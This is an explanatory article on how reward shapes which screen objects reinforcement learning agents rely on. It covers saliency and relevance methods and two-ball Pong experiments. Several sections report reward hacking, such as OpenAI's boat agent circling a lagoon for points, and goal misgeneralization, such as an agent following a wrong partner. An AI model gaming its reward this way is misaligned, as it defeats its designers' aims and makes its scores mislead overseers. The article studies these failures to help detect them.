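# How Rewards Shape What Reinforcement Learning Agents Attend To, and What Attention Reveals About Unintended Strategies

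## Reward, attention and unintended strategies: the background

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program learns to act by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Engineers use it to train game players, robot controllers and language models. The reward measures how well the program did, but doesn't show which parts of the input it should have used. A program that learns a video game from the screen receives every pixel, but nobody tells it that the ball matters and the scoreboard doesn't. During training, the program learns to depend on some parts of the picture more than others, and researchers call this dependence its attention. They measure it to understand how the choice of reward shapes what a program learns, and they also hope to catch programs that earn their reward in unintended ways.

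### How an agent learns from reward

The learning program is the *agent*, and whatever it interacts with is its *environment*. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the basic loop: the agent receives an observation, chooses an action using a rule called its *policy*, and receives a new observation from the environment. A *reward function* assigns a number to each action based on the action and the situation in which the agent took it. The sum of these numbers over an episode is the *return*, and the agent's task is to find a policy with the highest expected return.

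The Atari game Pong, in which two paddles bat a ball across the screen, is an example. The observation is a short stack of recent screen images, because a single image does not show which way the ball is moving. The actions move the paddle up or down. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when the agent misses it, and 0 otherwise. The policy is a neural network that turns the pixels into a probability for each action. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs and internal signals. The weights start out random, so the agent plays randomly at first.

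Training consists of changing the weights. *Policy gradient* methods do so directly. One of the earliest, REINFORCE, goes back to a 1992 article by R. J. Williams, and the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still presents its central result as the foundation of almost all policy optimization. The agent plays $N$ episodes of $T$ steps with its current policy, and the algorithm then estimates the direction in which to move the weights $\theta$:

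$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \approx \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_{i,t}\mid o_{i,t})\, G_{i,t}, \qquad G_{i,t}=\sum_{t'=t}^{T} r_{i,t'}$$

Here $J(\theta)$ is the expected return, and $\pi_\theta(a\mid o)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ after observation $o$. The gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the weights to make that action more likely. The factor $G$ is the sum of the rewards from that step onwards. It leaves out earlier rewards because, as *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) explains, an action cannot affect them. As *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) notes, a positive $G$ makes the action more probable in that situation, and a negative one makes it less probable. In Pong, the agent scores many frames after the stroke that won the point, so the update also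 credits the idle movements in between. These errors cancel out only over many games.

Attention follows from the formula, even though the formula has no term for it. A toy policy with two inputs illustrates this. Input $x_1$ is +1 when the ball is above the paddle and −1 when it is below. Input $x_2$ is +1 or −1 depending on the position of another object. The probability of moving up is $p=\sigma(w_1x_1+w_2x_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number into the range between 0 and 1. The gradient of the log-probability of the chosen move with respect to weight $w_k$ is $(1-p)x_k$ after a move up and $-p\,x_k$ after a move down.

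Suppose both weights start at zero, so that $p=0.5$, and a move towards the ball leads to a return of +1 and a move away to −1. If the ball is above and the paddle moves up, the update to $w_1$ is proportional to $0.5\times 1=+0.5$. If the ball is above and the paddle moves down, it is $-0.5\times(-1)=+0.5$. The two cases with the ball below also give +0.5. Every experience therefore raises $w_1$, and the ball's position has more influence on the next decision. If the other object moves independently of the ball, the updates to $w_2$ are +0.5 half of the time and −0.5 the other half, so they average to zero. The same principle holds in a real network with millions of weights, though far less neatly. Training strengthens the weights applied to an input when using that input is associated with a higher return.

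Reward affects attention in such an agent only by multiplying the changes to its weights. The score display is part of the image, but the algorithm does not take the reward from it.

Many current algorithms, however, use the reward twice. A2C (advantage actor-critic) and PPO (proximal policy optimization) subtract from the return an estimate of what the agent could have expected in that situation, so the policy changes only when the return is better or worse than expected. OpenAI's *Part 3*, a tutorial chapter on policy optimization, explains that a part of the network called the critic learns this estimate by minimising its squared error. In *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Beylier, Selder and colleagues (2025) trained A2C agents on Pong in which the critic and the policy (the "actor") share all layers up to the last hidden one. In such a network,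 the critic's errors also change the weights that the policy uses, so an object may gain influence because it helps to predict points, even if it doesn't help to choose a move.

### Two things called attention

An agent's attention here means how strongly each part of the input influences its network. Researchers measure this in two ways and call both "attention".

Some networks have attention built in. An attention layer computes weights that sum to one and mixes its inputs in those proportions. Anyone with access to the network can read these *attention weights* while the agent plays. The weights are part of the network's computation, but they describe only one layer, and earlier layers may already have blended information about several objects.

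Most networks that play Pong have no such layer. For these, researchers compute a *saliency map* afterwards, which scores every input feature by its estimated influence on the network's output or on an inner layer. There are several families of saliency methods, and they work on almost any architecture, but they only produce estimates. As Beylier and colleagues point out, saliency maps have no ground truth, and different methods can produce different maps of the same network.

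Both of these differ from human attention. A person who watches the ball may miss what happens at the edge of the screen, whereas the Pong network receives all the pixels of every frame at once. It has no gaze to direct, and a high saliency score does not imply effort or awareness. Reward and an object's conspicuousness can both attract people's attention, and Beylier and colleagues draw a parallel with this without assuming that the mechanisms are the same.

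### Distractors, spurious cues and "misallocated" attention

One of Beylier and colleagues' Pong variants has a second ball that carries no reward. This ball is a *distractor*, an object in the input that neither earns reward nor helps to earn it, so an agent could ignore it without losing reward.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that correlates with reward, or with the right action, during training but does not cause it. Suppose the screen also had a small light at its edge that stayed level with the ball in every training game. In the two-input policy above, $x_2$ would now equal $x_1$ in every frame. Both weights would receive +0.5 each time and grow at the same rate, and the reward would not favour the ball over the light. The agent would play well, but if someone then fixed the light at the top of the screen, the two terms would cancel whenever the ball was below the paddle, and the agent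 would move at random in just those frames. Image classifiers have made similar errors for years. Beylier and colleagues describe one that based its decision on a label printed at the bottom of the picture instead of on the object shown.

Attention to a distractor may simply be wasted, although it can also lead the agent to act on the wrong object. Attention to a spurious cue helps the agent as long as the cue predicts reward, so training performance doesn't reveal it. Detecting it requires separating the cue from the actual cause of reward, for instance with a perturbation test, which changes or removes one object and measures how the agent's behaviour or score changes.

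Calling attention *misallocated* presupposes a view of what the task needs. In Pong, a player that only tries to return the ball has little use for the opponent's paddle, while a player that aims its shots away from the opponent needs to know where the paddle is. A saliency map that highlights the paddle could therefore indicate waste in the first player and skill in the second. Whoever makes the judgement must first say which strategy the agent should follow, and if they get that wrong, the judgement is unreliable.

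### When the reward is wrong

Designers can rarely write down exactly what they want. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) therefore separates the true reward $R^*$, which expresses the designer's aim but which the agent cannot access directly, from the proxy reward $\hat R$, on which the agent trains. The proxy may be a formula written by hand or a model of human preferences. *Reward misspecification* occurs when the reward function ranks some behaviour differently than its designer would. *Reward hacking* is behaviour that scores well on a misspecified reward but defeats the designer's purpose.

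The standard example of both is an agent that OpenAI trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Jack Clark and Dario Amodei described the agent in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (December 2016). The game gives points for hitting targets along the route but none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect what most people would consider the aim of the game, which is to finish the race quickly and ahead of the other boats. The agent instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing its turns to when they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

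DeepMind (2020) attributes the CoastRunners case to faulty reward shaping, the practice of rewarding an agent for steps on the way to a goal. Such rewards can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based, which roughly means that the agent gains reward when it moves to a more promising state and loses the same amount when it moves back. With potential-based rewards, a boat that returned to its starting point would have gained nothing from the circle, but the CoastRunners targets gave it a reward on every lap.

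Researchers disagree about where reward hacking begins. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* defines it as any case where some action in some state has a proxy reward far above its true reward. This definition is simple but broad, since a policy might pass through one such state and still do its job. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) compares whole policies instead. Under its definition, an agent optimized for the proxy is hacking if it collects less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. If the true reward is for finishing the race and the base policy is ordinary human play, the circling boat is reward hacking.

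In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected proxy return can never lower the expected true return. They proved that, across all stochastic policies, this holds only if one of the two reward functions is constant, so the condition is useless as a practical guarantee. The result does not show whether a particular agent will ever find the behaviour on which the two rewards diverge.

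Whether the boat's attention is misallocated also depends on the standard used to judge it. An agent that circles in a lagoon would likely depend much more on the three targets than on the rest of the course. This attention would be misplaced for the race but appropriate for the reward that OpenAI actually used.

### When the reward is right and the goal is still wrong

An agent trained on a correct reward can also competently pursue the wrong goal in new situations, which is called *goal misgeneralization*. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) describes an agent that keeps its skills in a changed environment but earns little reward, because it acts as if it were optimizing something else. The paper gives two conditions that are necessary but not sufficient for this to happen. The training environment must be varied enough to teach robust skills,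 and some proxy must correlate with the intended objective in training but not in the new environment. For example, if a coin is always at the end of the level in training, reaching the end is a proxy for getting the coin, but it stops being one when the coin is moved.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, give an example in which the proxy is another player. Their agent had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the start, with positive reward for each correct sphere and negative reward for each wrong one. During training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that took a wrong order. The agent still steered competently around obstacles, but it followed the anti-expert and accumulated negative reward, even though it could observe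 its past reward.

The partner's path was a spurious cue. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, the agent got stuck, which they count as a loss of capability and not as a wrong goal. Their definition concerns only behaviour, so an agent need not have an inner representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue it.

The boat and the sphere-visiting agent both followed an *unintended strategy*, a learned way of earning reward that the designer did not want. The boat did so because its reward function was bad, and a better one would have helped. The sphere-visiting agent already had a correct reward function, but its training environment was ambiguous, so it needed more varied training, for example with partners that were sometimes wrong.

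### Why the score is not enough

The scores did not reveal either strategy. The boat scored high because its score counted the same targets as the faulty reward, and the other agent scored high in training because the expert was always right. More training or a larger network does not reliably help, and may make the problem worse. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built four environments with misspecified rewards and found that more capable agents typically earned higher proxy reward and lower true reward, so a developer who tracked only the proxy would have mistaken the decline for progress. In some instances, the true reward dropped sharply once capability passed a threshold.

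A short video was enough to show what was wrong with the boat, without a saliency map. Measuring attention is more useful when the unintended strategy looks like the intended one, as it did while the agent followed an expert partner, or when there is too much behaviour for anyone to watch. An agent that merely follows its partner should depend heavily on the partner's position and hardly at all on its own past reward. If a measurement could show this during training, the developer could detect the problem before the partner went wrong.

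The first question is whether changing only the reward shifts an agent's attention. The second is whether measuring attention can expose a strategy that nobody intended. A positive answer to the first does not settle the second, because different strategies may rely on the same objects. For example, a Pong player that tries to win the point and one that tries to keep the rally going both need to track the ball and their own paddle. Answering the first question only requires holding the picture constant, varying the reward and comparing attention. Answering the second also requires a prediction about behaviour and a test that the prediction could fail.

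## Measuring attention object by object

To compare two agents' attention, researchers need a number for every object on the screen. They usually score each pixel by its influence on the network, then combine the scores of the pixels in each object. Both steps involve choices that can change the result. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) surveys the scoring methods and concludes that all of them rest on assumptions, which researchers should report along with their heatmaps.

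### Gradients and SmoothGrad

The simplest score is the gradient, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used to study image classifiers. For an input $x$ and a network output $y$, the score of pixel $p$ is

$$S_p(x)=\left|\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}\right|$$

A pixel's score is the rate at which the output changes when the pixel becomes slightly brighter or darker. A single backward pass through the network gives the scores of all pixels. Simonyan and colleagues justify the method by approximating the network near the given image with a linear function, in which the size of a pixel's weight measures the pixel's importance.

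The approximation fails when the output has levelled off. Suppose the output is $\min(1,x)$ and the pixel $x$ has the value 2. The gradient is zero, yet setting the pixel to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. A high gradient can also mislead, because it describes how the output could change rather than what produced its present value. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017) gives the example of a car detector, whose gradient shows what would make the picture more or less a car, but not what makes it a car. In Pong, a black pixel beside the ball may have a large gradient because a bright pixel there would resemble a ball in a slightly different place.

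Gradients also produce grainy maps. The method introduced in *SmoothGrad* (2017) reduces the grain by adding random noise to $N$ copies of the input and averaging their gradients:

$$S_p(x)=\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\partial y}{\partial x_p}(x+\varepsilon_i)\right|,\qquad \varepsilon_i\sim\mathcal N(0,\sigma^2)$$

Beylier and colleagues used 20 copies and $\sigma=0.1$, and took the absolute value after averaging, so gradients with opposite signs cancel. If a pixel's gradient is +1 in ten copies and −1 in the other ten, its score is 0, whereas taking absolute values first would give 1. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) points out that SmoothGrad inherits any sensitivity the underlying method has to transformations of the input.

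### Blurring one part of the picture

Perturbation methods change part of the input and measure how the output responds. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, developed a version for game-playing agents that blurs a small region around one location:

$$\Phi(I,p)=I\odot(1-M_p)+A(I)\odot M_p,\qquad S_p=\tfrac12\left\lVert \pi_u(I)-\pi_u(\Phi(I,p))\right\rVert^2$$

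$I$ is the current frame, $A(I)$ is a blurred copy of it, and $\odot$ denotes pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The mask $M_p$ is largest at location $p$ and fades out around it, so the result is the original frame with a blurred patch around $p$. Earlier frames are unchanged. $\pi_u$ is the network's output for the actions just before it is converted to probabilities.

Blurring part of the picture mostly removes information. A blur over the Pong ball, for example, makes the ball's position uncertain. Researchers had previously covered regions with grey squares, which add edges and a colour that weren't in the picture, and the network may respond to those.

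The method is slow because every location needs its own run through the network. Greydanus and colleagues scored only every fifth pixel in each direction, which reduces 6,400 runs for an 80-by-80 frame to 256. The blur is also wide compared with a small ball. Its mask has a standard deviation of five pixels, so a blur centred five pixels from the ball still affects the ball at about 61% of the mask's peak strength. As a result, part of the ball's influence is counted toward the empty field around it. The formula also squares the change, so an object that shifts the output twice as much scores four times as high. Percentages from this method are therefore not on the same scale as those from a method without the square.

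### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, goes back to Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*. It treats the network's output as an amount of *relevance* and divides it among the neurons of the layer below, then among those of the next layer down, until it reaches the pixels. At each stage the total stays the same:

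$$\sum_p R_p=\dots=\sum_j R_j=\sum_k R_k=f(x)$$

This is the conservation rule. It does not determine how to divide the relevance, so LRP also needs a propagation rule. A common one is the αβ-rule:

$$R_j=\sum_k\left(\alpha\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^+}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^+}-\beta\,\frac{(a_jw_{jk})^-}{\sum_{j'}(a_{j'}w_{j'k})^-}\right)R_k,\qquad \alpha-\beta=1$$

Here $a_j$ is the activation of the lower neuron and $w_{jk}$ is the weight of its connection to the upper neuron. The superscripts + and − select the positive and negative contributions. Suppose an upper neuron has a relevance of 0.8 and receives contributions of 3, 1 and −2 from three lower neurons. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$, the lower neurons are assigned relevances of 0.6, 0.2 and 0. With $\alpha=2$ and $\beta=1$, they are assigned 1.2, 0.4 and −0.8. Both sets add up to 0.8, but only the second shows that the third neuron's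 contribution was negative.

Beylier and colleagues chose $\alpha=1$, $\beta=0$ for Pong and the other Atari games, where pixel values and hidden activations can't be negative. For simulated arms, whose inputs can be negative, they chose $\alpha=2$, $\beta=1$. At the first layer they always switched to the $w^2$-rule, which comes from *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015):

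$$R_i=\sum_j\frac{w_{ij}^2}{\sum_{i'}w_{i'j}^2}R_j$$

This formula does not include the pixel's own value. A black pixel and a white pixel in the image patch that a first-layer neuron covers receive equal relevance if their connections are equally strong, so the edge of an object is never perfectly sharp on the map.

Although conservation guarantees that the scores add up, Sarpong and Commey note that under certain rules LRP can assign relevance to an input with no effect on the output. Suppose a network has three hidden neurons, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ both copy the input $x_1$, $h_3$ copies $x_2$, and the output is $h_1-h_2+h_3$. The two copies of $x_1$ cancel, so $x_1$ has no effect and its gradient is zero. But if both inputs equal 1, the rule with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0$ ignores the negative connection from $h_2$ and gives $h_1$ and $h_3$ half of the relevance each, so $x_1$ receives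 half of the total. Similarly, LRP could assign relevance to a distractor in Pong even if the agent had learned to cancel it out in this way.

### Attention weights

Agents with a built-in attention layer offer a fifth measure. The layer computes a score $s_i$ for each of its inputs, converts the scores into weights and uses these to mix the vectors $v_i$ that the inputs carry:

$$w_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}},\qquad \text{output}=\sum_i w_iv_i$$

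These weights require no estimation, but they leave out the size of the vectors the layer mixes. An input with a weight of 0.7 and a vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.07, while one with a weight of 0.3 and a vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.6. The weights may also be arbitrary, because if two inputs carry the same vector, the layer can split their combined weight in any proportion without changing the output. Sarpong and Commey cite research on language models in which quite different attention weights led to nearly identical predictions.

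In networks with several attention layers, the later layers receive vectors that already mix information from several inputs. Attention rollout traces attention back to the original inputs by multiplying the layers' attention matrices together, after averaging each with the identity matrix to account for information that bypasses the layer. It still ignores the vectors' sizes. Other researchers have extended LRP to such networks.

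### From pixels to an attention profile

We can learn little about an agent in general from a heatmap of one frame. Beylier and colleagues (*Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, 2026) condense many heatmaps into an *attention profile*, with one value per object. The calculation for Pong has five steps.

1. They collect 50 inputs of four consecutive frames each and label every pixel by object. In their own Pong variants, software assigns the labels by colour. Each input must be unique and contain all the objects without overlap. The inputs come from ten untrained and ten trained A2C agents, and the set stays the same for all measurements.
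2. For each input, they use LRP to pass the network's output back to its last hidden layer, which has 512 neurons. They keep the smallest group of neurons that covers at least 90% of the relevance, to reduce noise and computing time.
3. For each neuron in this group, they run LRP a second time. They give that neuron a relevance of 1 and all others 0, and pass this back to the pixels. The result is a map of where the neuron's activation comes from.
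4. They add up each map's relevance over the pixels of each object.
5. They multiply these sums by the neuron's relevance from step 2, add up the products over the retained neurons, and average over the 50 inputs.

As a formula, the value for object $o$ is

$$h(o)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\sum_{k\in S}R_k(x)\sum_{p\in o}R_p^{(k)}(x)$$

where $X$ is the set of inputs, $S$ the set of retained neurons, $R_k$ the relevance of neuron $k$ for the output, and $R_p^{(k)}$ the relevance of pixel $p$ for that neuron.

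Take a single input whose output relevance is 1, with two retained neurons. The first has a relevance of 0.6, and its map gives 0.5 to the ball, 0.3 to the paddle and 0.2 to a second ball. The second has a relevance of 0.3 and gives 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The profile is then:

- ball: $0.6\times0.5+0.3\times0.2=0.36$
- paddle: $0.6\times0.3+0.3\times0.7=0.39$
- second ball: $0.6\times0.2+0.3\times0.1=0.15$

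The ball dominates the more important neuron, but the paddle comes out slightly ahead because the other neuron depends on it so heavily.

These values add up to 0.90 because the calculation drops the neurons behind the remaining 0.10. Dividing by 0.90 turns them into shares of 40%, 43% and 17%. This division never changes the order of the objects within one agent, but it can change which of two agents scores higher on an object. Suppose another agent has raw values of 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10, with the rest of its relevance on the background. Its raw value for the ball is lower than the first agent's (0.30 against 0.36), but its share is higher (50% against 40%). Raw values also grow with the size of the network's outputs, which is unrelated to how the network divides its attention. The published formula doesn't include this division, though Beylier and colleagues report their results as proportions.

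Shares also have a drawback, because they must add up to 100% and therefore depend on which objects are on the list. If the researcher removes the second ball from the list in the example, the shares of the ball and paddle rise to 48% and 52%, although the network hasn't changed. This makes it hard to compare ordinary Pong directly with two-ball Pong. Beylier and colleagues restrict their statistical comparison to the two variants that contain a second ball.

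The profile also separates objects that a network may use together. To intercept a ball, an agent needs the distance between the ball and the paddle, which belongs to neither object alone. Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that labelling by object can hide relations such as distances and velocities.

### Adding up or averaging over an object

*Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) uses an earlier version of the method, which in step 4 divides an object's relevance by the number of its pixels with non-zero relevance. The later, five-step version above omits this division, so the two versions can rank a small and a large object in opposite orders.

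Suppose the ball has 4 pixels with a relevance of 0.05 each and the paddle 30 pixels with 0.01 each.

| Object | Pixels | Relevance per pixel | 2024 version (average) | Later version (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Paddle | 30 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |

On identical maps, the ball receives five times as much attention as the paddle under the 2024 version of the measure, but the paddle receives one and a half times as much as the ball under the later version.

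The sum is suited to measuring how much the network depends on an object as a whole, but it favours large objects. If a map spread relevance evenly over the screen, the sum would rank objects by area. The average corrects for area but measures only how concentrated the relevance is. Because it skips pixels with zero relevance, it would stay at 0.01 even if only 3 of the paddle's 30 pixels had any relevance, while the sum would drop to 0.03. Comparing an object's share of the relevance with its share of the area could account for both its total relevance and its size. In the example, the ball has 40% of the two objects' relevance but only 12% of their pixels. Attention weights pose the same problem when one kind of object occupies more of a layer's inputs than another.

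The two versions also differ in their inputs. In the 2024 version, the researchers drew 150 inputs from ten episodes played by an agent. A change in the profile during training could therefore have come from a change in the network or from the new situations that a better player reaches. The later version uses a fixed set of inputs, which rules out the second explanation. The 2024 paper also had a second measure, of the combinations of objects to which single neurons responded. An object counted as part of a combination if its average relevance exceeded a quarter of the highest value for that neuron. This measure captures some of the joint use of objects that the attention profile misses, but the result depends on the threshold.

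### Five safeguards against misreading

Researchers have often inferred a trained agent's strategy from a few heatmaps, usually without testing the inference. Beylier and colleagues propose a five-part framework to make such conclusions more reliable, and the attention profile is only the first part.

| Part | What the researcher does | Error it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| Quantify | Averages saliency per object over many inputs | Choosing frames that fit a story |
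| Compare conditions | Changes one factor, such as the reward, and keeps the picture the same | Mistaking the method's preference for large, bright or sharp-edged objects for a property of the agent |
| Check behaviour | Tests what the agent does, for instance after changing an object | Assuming that the policy uses whatever the map highlights |
| Follow training | Measures the profile repeatedly on the same inputs | Mistaking a fixed feature of the pictures for something the agent learned |
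| Repeat with other methods | Recomputes the profile from other saliency maps | Relying on a quirk of one method |

Comparing conditions is important because it can control for bias in LRP. If LRP exaggerates attention to the paddle by the same amount in two groups of agents, the exaggeration can't explain a difference between them. This requires the paddle to look alike in both conditions, which is why the Pong variants share their graphics.

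Beylier and colleagues repeated the measurement using gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring alongside LRP, but this provides weaker evidence than four independent methods would. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, and they describe the gradient as a building block of LRP, so these three methods are not independent of one another. Blurring is the most independent check because it involves altering the picture and observing what the network does.

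The repetitions also measure something slightly different from the LRP profile, which weights each neuron of the last hidden layer by its contribution to the output. The other three methods, as adapted by Beylier and colleagues, stop at the hidden layer and omit these weights. An object that strongly affects neurons with little bearing on the action could therefore score high with blurring and low with LRP, and both results would be correct. Explanation methods often disagree in any case. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks by Krishna and colleagues, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

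### Testing whether two groups differ

Agents that start from different random weights develop somewhat different profiles, even under the same reward. Beylier and colleagues therefore use ANOSIM (analysis of similarities) to test whether the distances between profiles are larger across rewards than within the same reward.

The test computes the distance between every pair of agents and ranks these distances from smallest to largest. It then compares the average rank of pairs from different groups, $\bar r_B$, with that of pairs from the same group, $\bar r_W$. For $n$ agents, the formula in UW Pressbooks' *Group Comparisons* is

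$$R=\frac{\bar r_B-\bar r_W}{n(n-1)/4}$$

Suppose three agents give the ball 40, 41 and 42% of their attention and three others give it 46, 47 and 48%. There are 15 pairs of agents, ranked from the smallest difference to the largest. The six pairs within a group differ by at most 2 points, so they take ranks 1 to 6, with an average of 3.5. The nine pairs across groups differ by at least 4 points and take ranks 7 to 15, with an average of 11. $R$ is therefore $(11-3.5)/7.5=1$, the highest possible value. An $R$ near 0 means that agents in the same group differ about as much as agents in different groups.

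As PRIMER-e's *PERMANOVA versus ANOSIM* explains, $R$ has a fixed scale from −1 to +1, so it can directly measure how strongly the groups differ. But the test uses only ranks, so $R$ would still be 1 if the second group gave the ball 86, 87 and 88% of its attention. A high value shows that the groups hardly overlap, but a reader has to check the profiles to see which objects differ and by how much.

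To obtain a p-value, the test shuffles the group labels many times and recalculates $R$ after each shuffle. If $b$ of $m$ shuffles reach at least the observed $R$, then

$$p=\frac{b+1}{m+1}$$

The added 1 counts the observed grouping as one of the possible arrangements. Beylier and colleagues used 99 shuffles, so the smallest p-value they could obtain was $1/100=0.01$. Their text correctly reports $p=0.01$, which means that no shuffle matched the real grouping. Some of their figure captions give $p<0.01$, which 99 shuffles can't produce. They used scikit-bio's *skbio.stats.distance.anosim*, whose default of 999 shuffles would have allowed values down to 0.001.

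### How much the profile depends on the measurement

Beylier and colleagues also tested how their choices affect the profile. For each game, they varied the number of inputs between 5 and 200 and the share of relevance that the retained neurons must cover between 10 and 100%, in 3,072 combinations. The number of inputs changed the values, but the overall pattern held even with few inputs. They chose 50 because larger sets take longer to compute. In Breakout, they also compared the fixed set of inputs with new sets collected at each measurement. The final profiles were similar, although for two of the four algorithms the amount of attention to the ball and the bricks differed at some points during training.

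Object size has a clearer effect. When the researchers doubled the size of the ball in Pong but not the paddles, the ball received substantially more attention even before training. An untrained network has learned nothing about the ball, so this increase can't reflect a strategy. It presumably comes from the extra pixels and the way random filters respond to a larger shape. Attention to the paddles then fell during training, whereas it rose slightly in the normal game. The agents also learned faster, in about 2 million steps instead of 3 million, which suggests that the larger ball made the game easier and changed what the agents needed to learn. Size therefore affects both the measurement and the agent, and Beylier and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate the two effects.

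Changing the speed gives a cleaner comparison because every object keeps its appearance. With a faster ball and an unchanged paddle, agents attended much more to their own paddle, eventually more than to the opponent's. This makes sense if a faster ball leaves less room for error in positioning the paddle. Each of these configurations had only three agents, so the size of the effects is uncertain.

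Labelling errors matter less in the Pong variants, where software can identify every object by its colour, than in settings where a person or a segmentation model has to find the objects. To test the effect of these errors, Beylier and colleagues took one agent trained to steer a remote-controlled car and labelled 100 of its inputs at four levels of detail, from whole objects such as the car down to individual geometric parts. They then swapped labels, reassigned objects to the background, or enlarged their outlines, each with a given probability. Profiles with a few large objects changed most when an object was reassigned to the background, and profiles with many small parts changed most when labels were swapped. The test measured only how much the profiles changed, so it can't show which profile was right. The researchers advise caution at the finest level, where the parts may be smaller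 than the details a saliency map can resolve.

The saliency methods differ most in how much saliency they place on the background. To compare them, the researchers included all unlabelled pixels in the profile and averaged over 50 agents per Pong variant. LRP placed the most saliency on the objects, while gradients, SmoothGrad and blurring each placed more than 60% on the background. A profile that covers only the objects therefore includes less than 40% of the saliency from these three methods.

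Beylier and colleagues regard this as support for choosing LRP as their main method. LRP maps are easier to divide among objects, but they aren't necessarily more accurate. Some background saliency is an artefact, such as that produced when a blur five pixels away reaches the ball, but some may be real, since an agent that tracks a ball should respond if a bright spot appears on the empty field. Saliency can also spill onto the wrong object. The three other methods assigned more attention to the agent's displayed score than LRP did, and Beylier and colleagues suggest that saliency from the paddle spreads onto the score when the paddle is near the top of the screen. If so, a profile based on gradients could make an agent appear to read its score when it is only tracking its paddle.

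## Pong with a second ball: the same picture under different rewards

Beylier and colleagues trained agents on three versions of Pong with different rewards to find out whether reward shifts an agent's attention. They presented the experiment in 2024 at a workshop at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, and repeated it in their later paper with the revised measurements.

### The rules of the three versions

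In every version, the agent controls one paddle and a fixed program controls the other. The screen measures 84 by 84 pixels. Paddles move 2 pixels per frame, and balls move 4 pixels horizontally and 2 vertically. The first ball always rebounds off the walls and both paddles, and each point played with it brings the usual reward of +1 or −1. The other rules differ:

| | Baseline Pong (v0) | Distractor Pong (v1) | Dual Pong (v2) |
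|---|---|---|---|
| Second ball | none | yes | yes |
| Reward for the second ball | – | none | +1 for each hit, −1 for each miss |
| Second ball and the opponent's paddle | – | rebounds | passes through |
| Points the agent needs to win | 21 | 21 | 41 |
| Points the opponent needs to win | 21 | 21 | 21 |

A round ends only when one side scores with the first ball, and both balls then return to the middle. So missing the second ball in Distractor Pong has no consequence. The opponent's program keeps its paddle level with the first ball in all three versions.

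Both balls leave the middle in the same horizontal direction, chosen at random, and in opposite vertical directions. If they head for the agent, they arrive after about ten frames, roughly 40 pixels apart. The researchers chose this start so that the agent has to decide which ball to hit first. The rules determine what each choice is worth within the round:

| Ball the agent hits | Distractor Pong | Dual Pong |
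|---|---|---|
| First | +1 or −1, depending on who wins the point | −1 for missing the second ball, then +1 or −1: a total of 0 or −2 |
| Second | −1 for missing the first ball | +1 for the hit and −1 for the miss: a total of 0 |

In Distractor Pong, the agent should always take the first ball. In Dual Pong, taking the second ball is never worse within the round, and it is better when later rewards are worth less. The training algorithm reduces the value of a reward by 1% for every step the agent has to wait, so a point won 50 steps later is worth 0.61. This lowers the best total from taking the first ball from 0 to −0.39. The calculation leaves out later rounds, where letting the first ball go has a further disadvantage because it brings the opponent closer to 21 points and the end of the game.

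### The order in which objects gain attention

Beylier and colleagues trained ten A2C agents per version and measured their attention profiles throughout training. In all three versions, the displayed scores dominated attention at first, followed by the ball or balls, then the opponent's paddle, and finally the agent's own paddle. Early in training, attention hardly differed between objects that look alike, such as the two balls, but the differences grew as training continued.

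The agents probably did not learn the early focus on the scores, because summing saliency over pixels favours large objects even in an untrained network. The June 2024 version averaged over pixels instead, and the researchers found no such focus. They described the first phase as noise, with attention spread over many objects.

In that version, Beylier and colleagues also timed the phases using their measure of which combinations of objects single neurons respond to. A phase began when its first combination exceeded 25% of that combination's maximum. They expressed this moment as a percentage of the time the agent took to reach its best score. In ten agents per version, combinations of balls alone came first, then combinations of balls with the opponent, and finally those with the agent's own paddle. In the agents they plotted, neurons first responded to both balls together, and later to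 the first ball alone in Distractor Pong and to each ball individually in Dual Pong.

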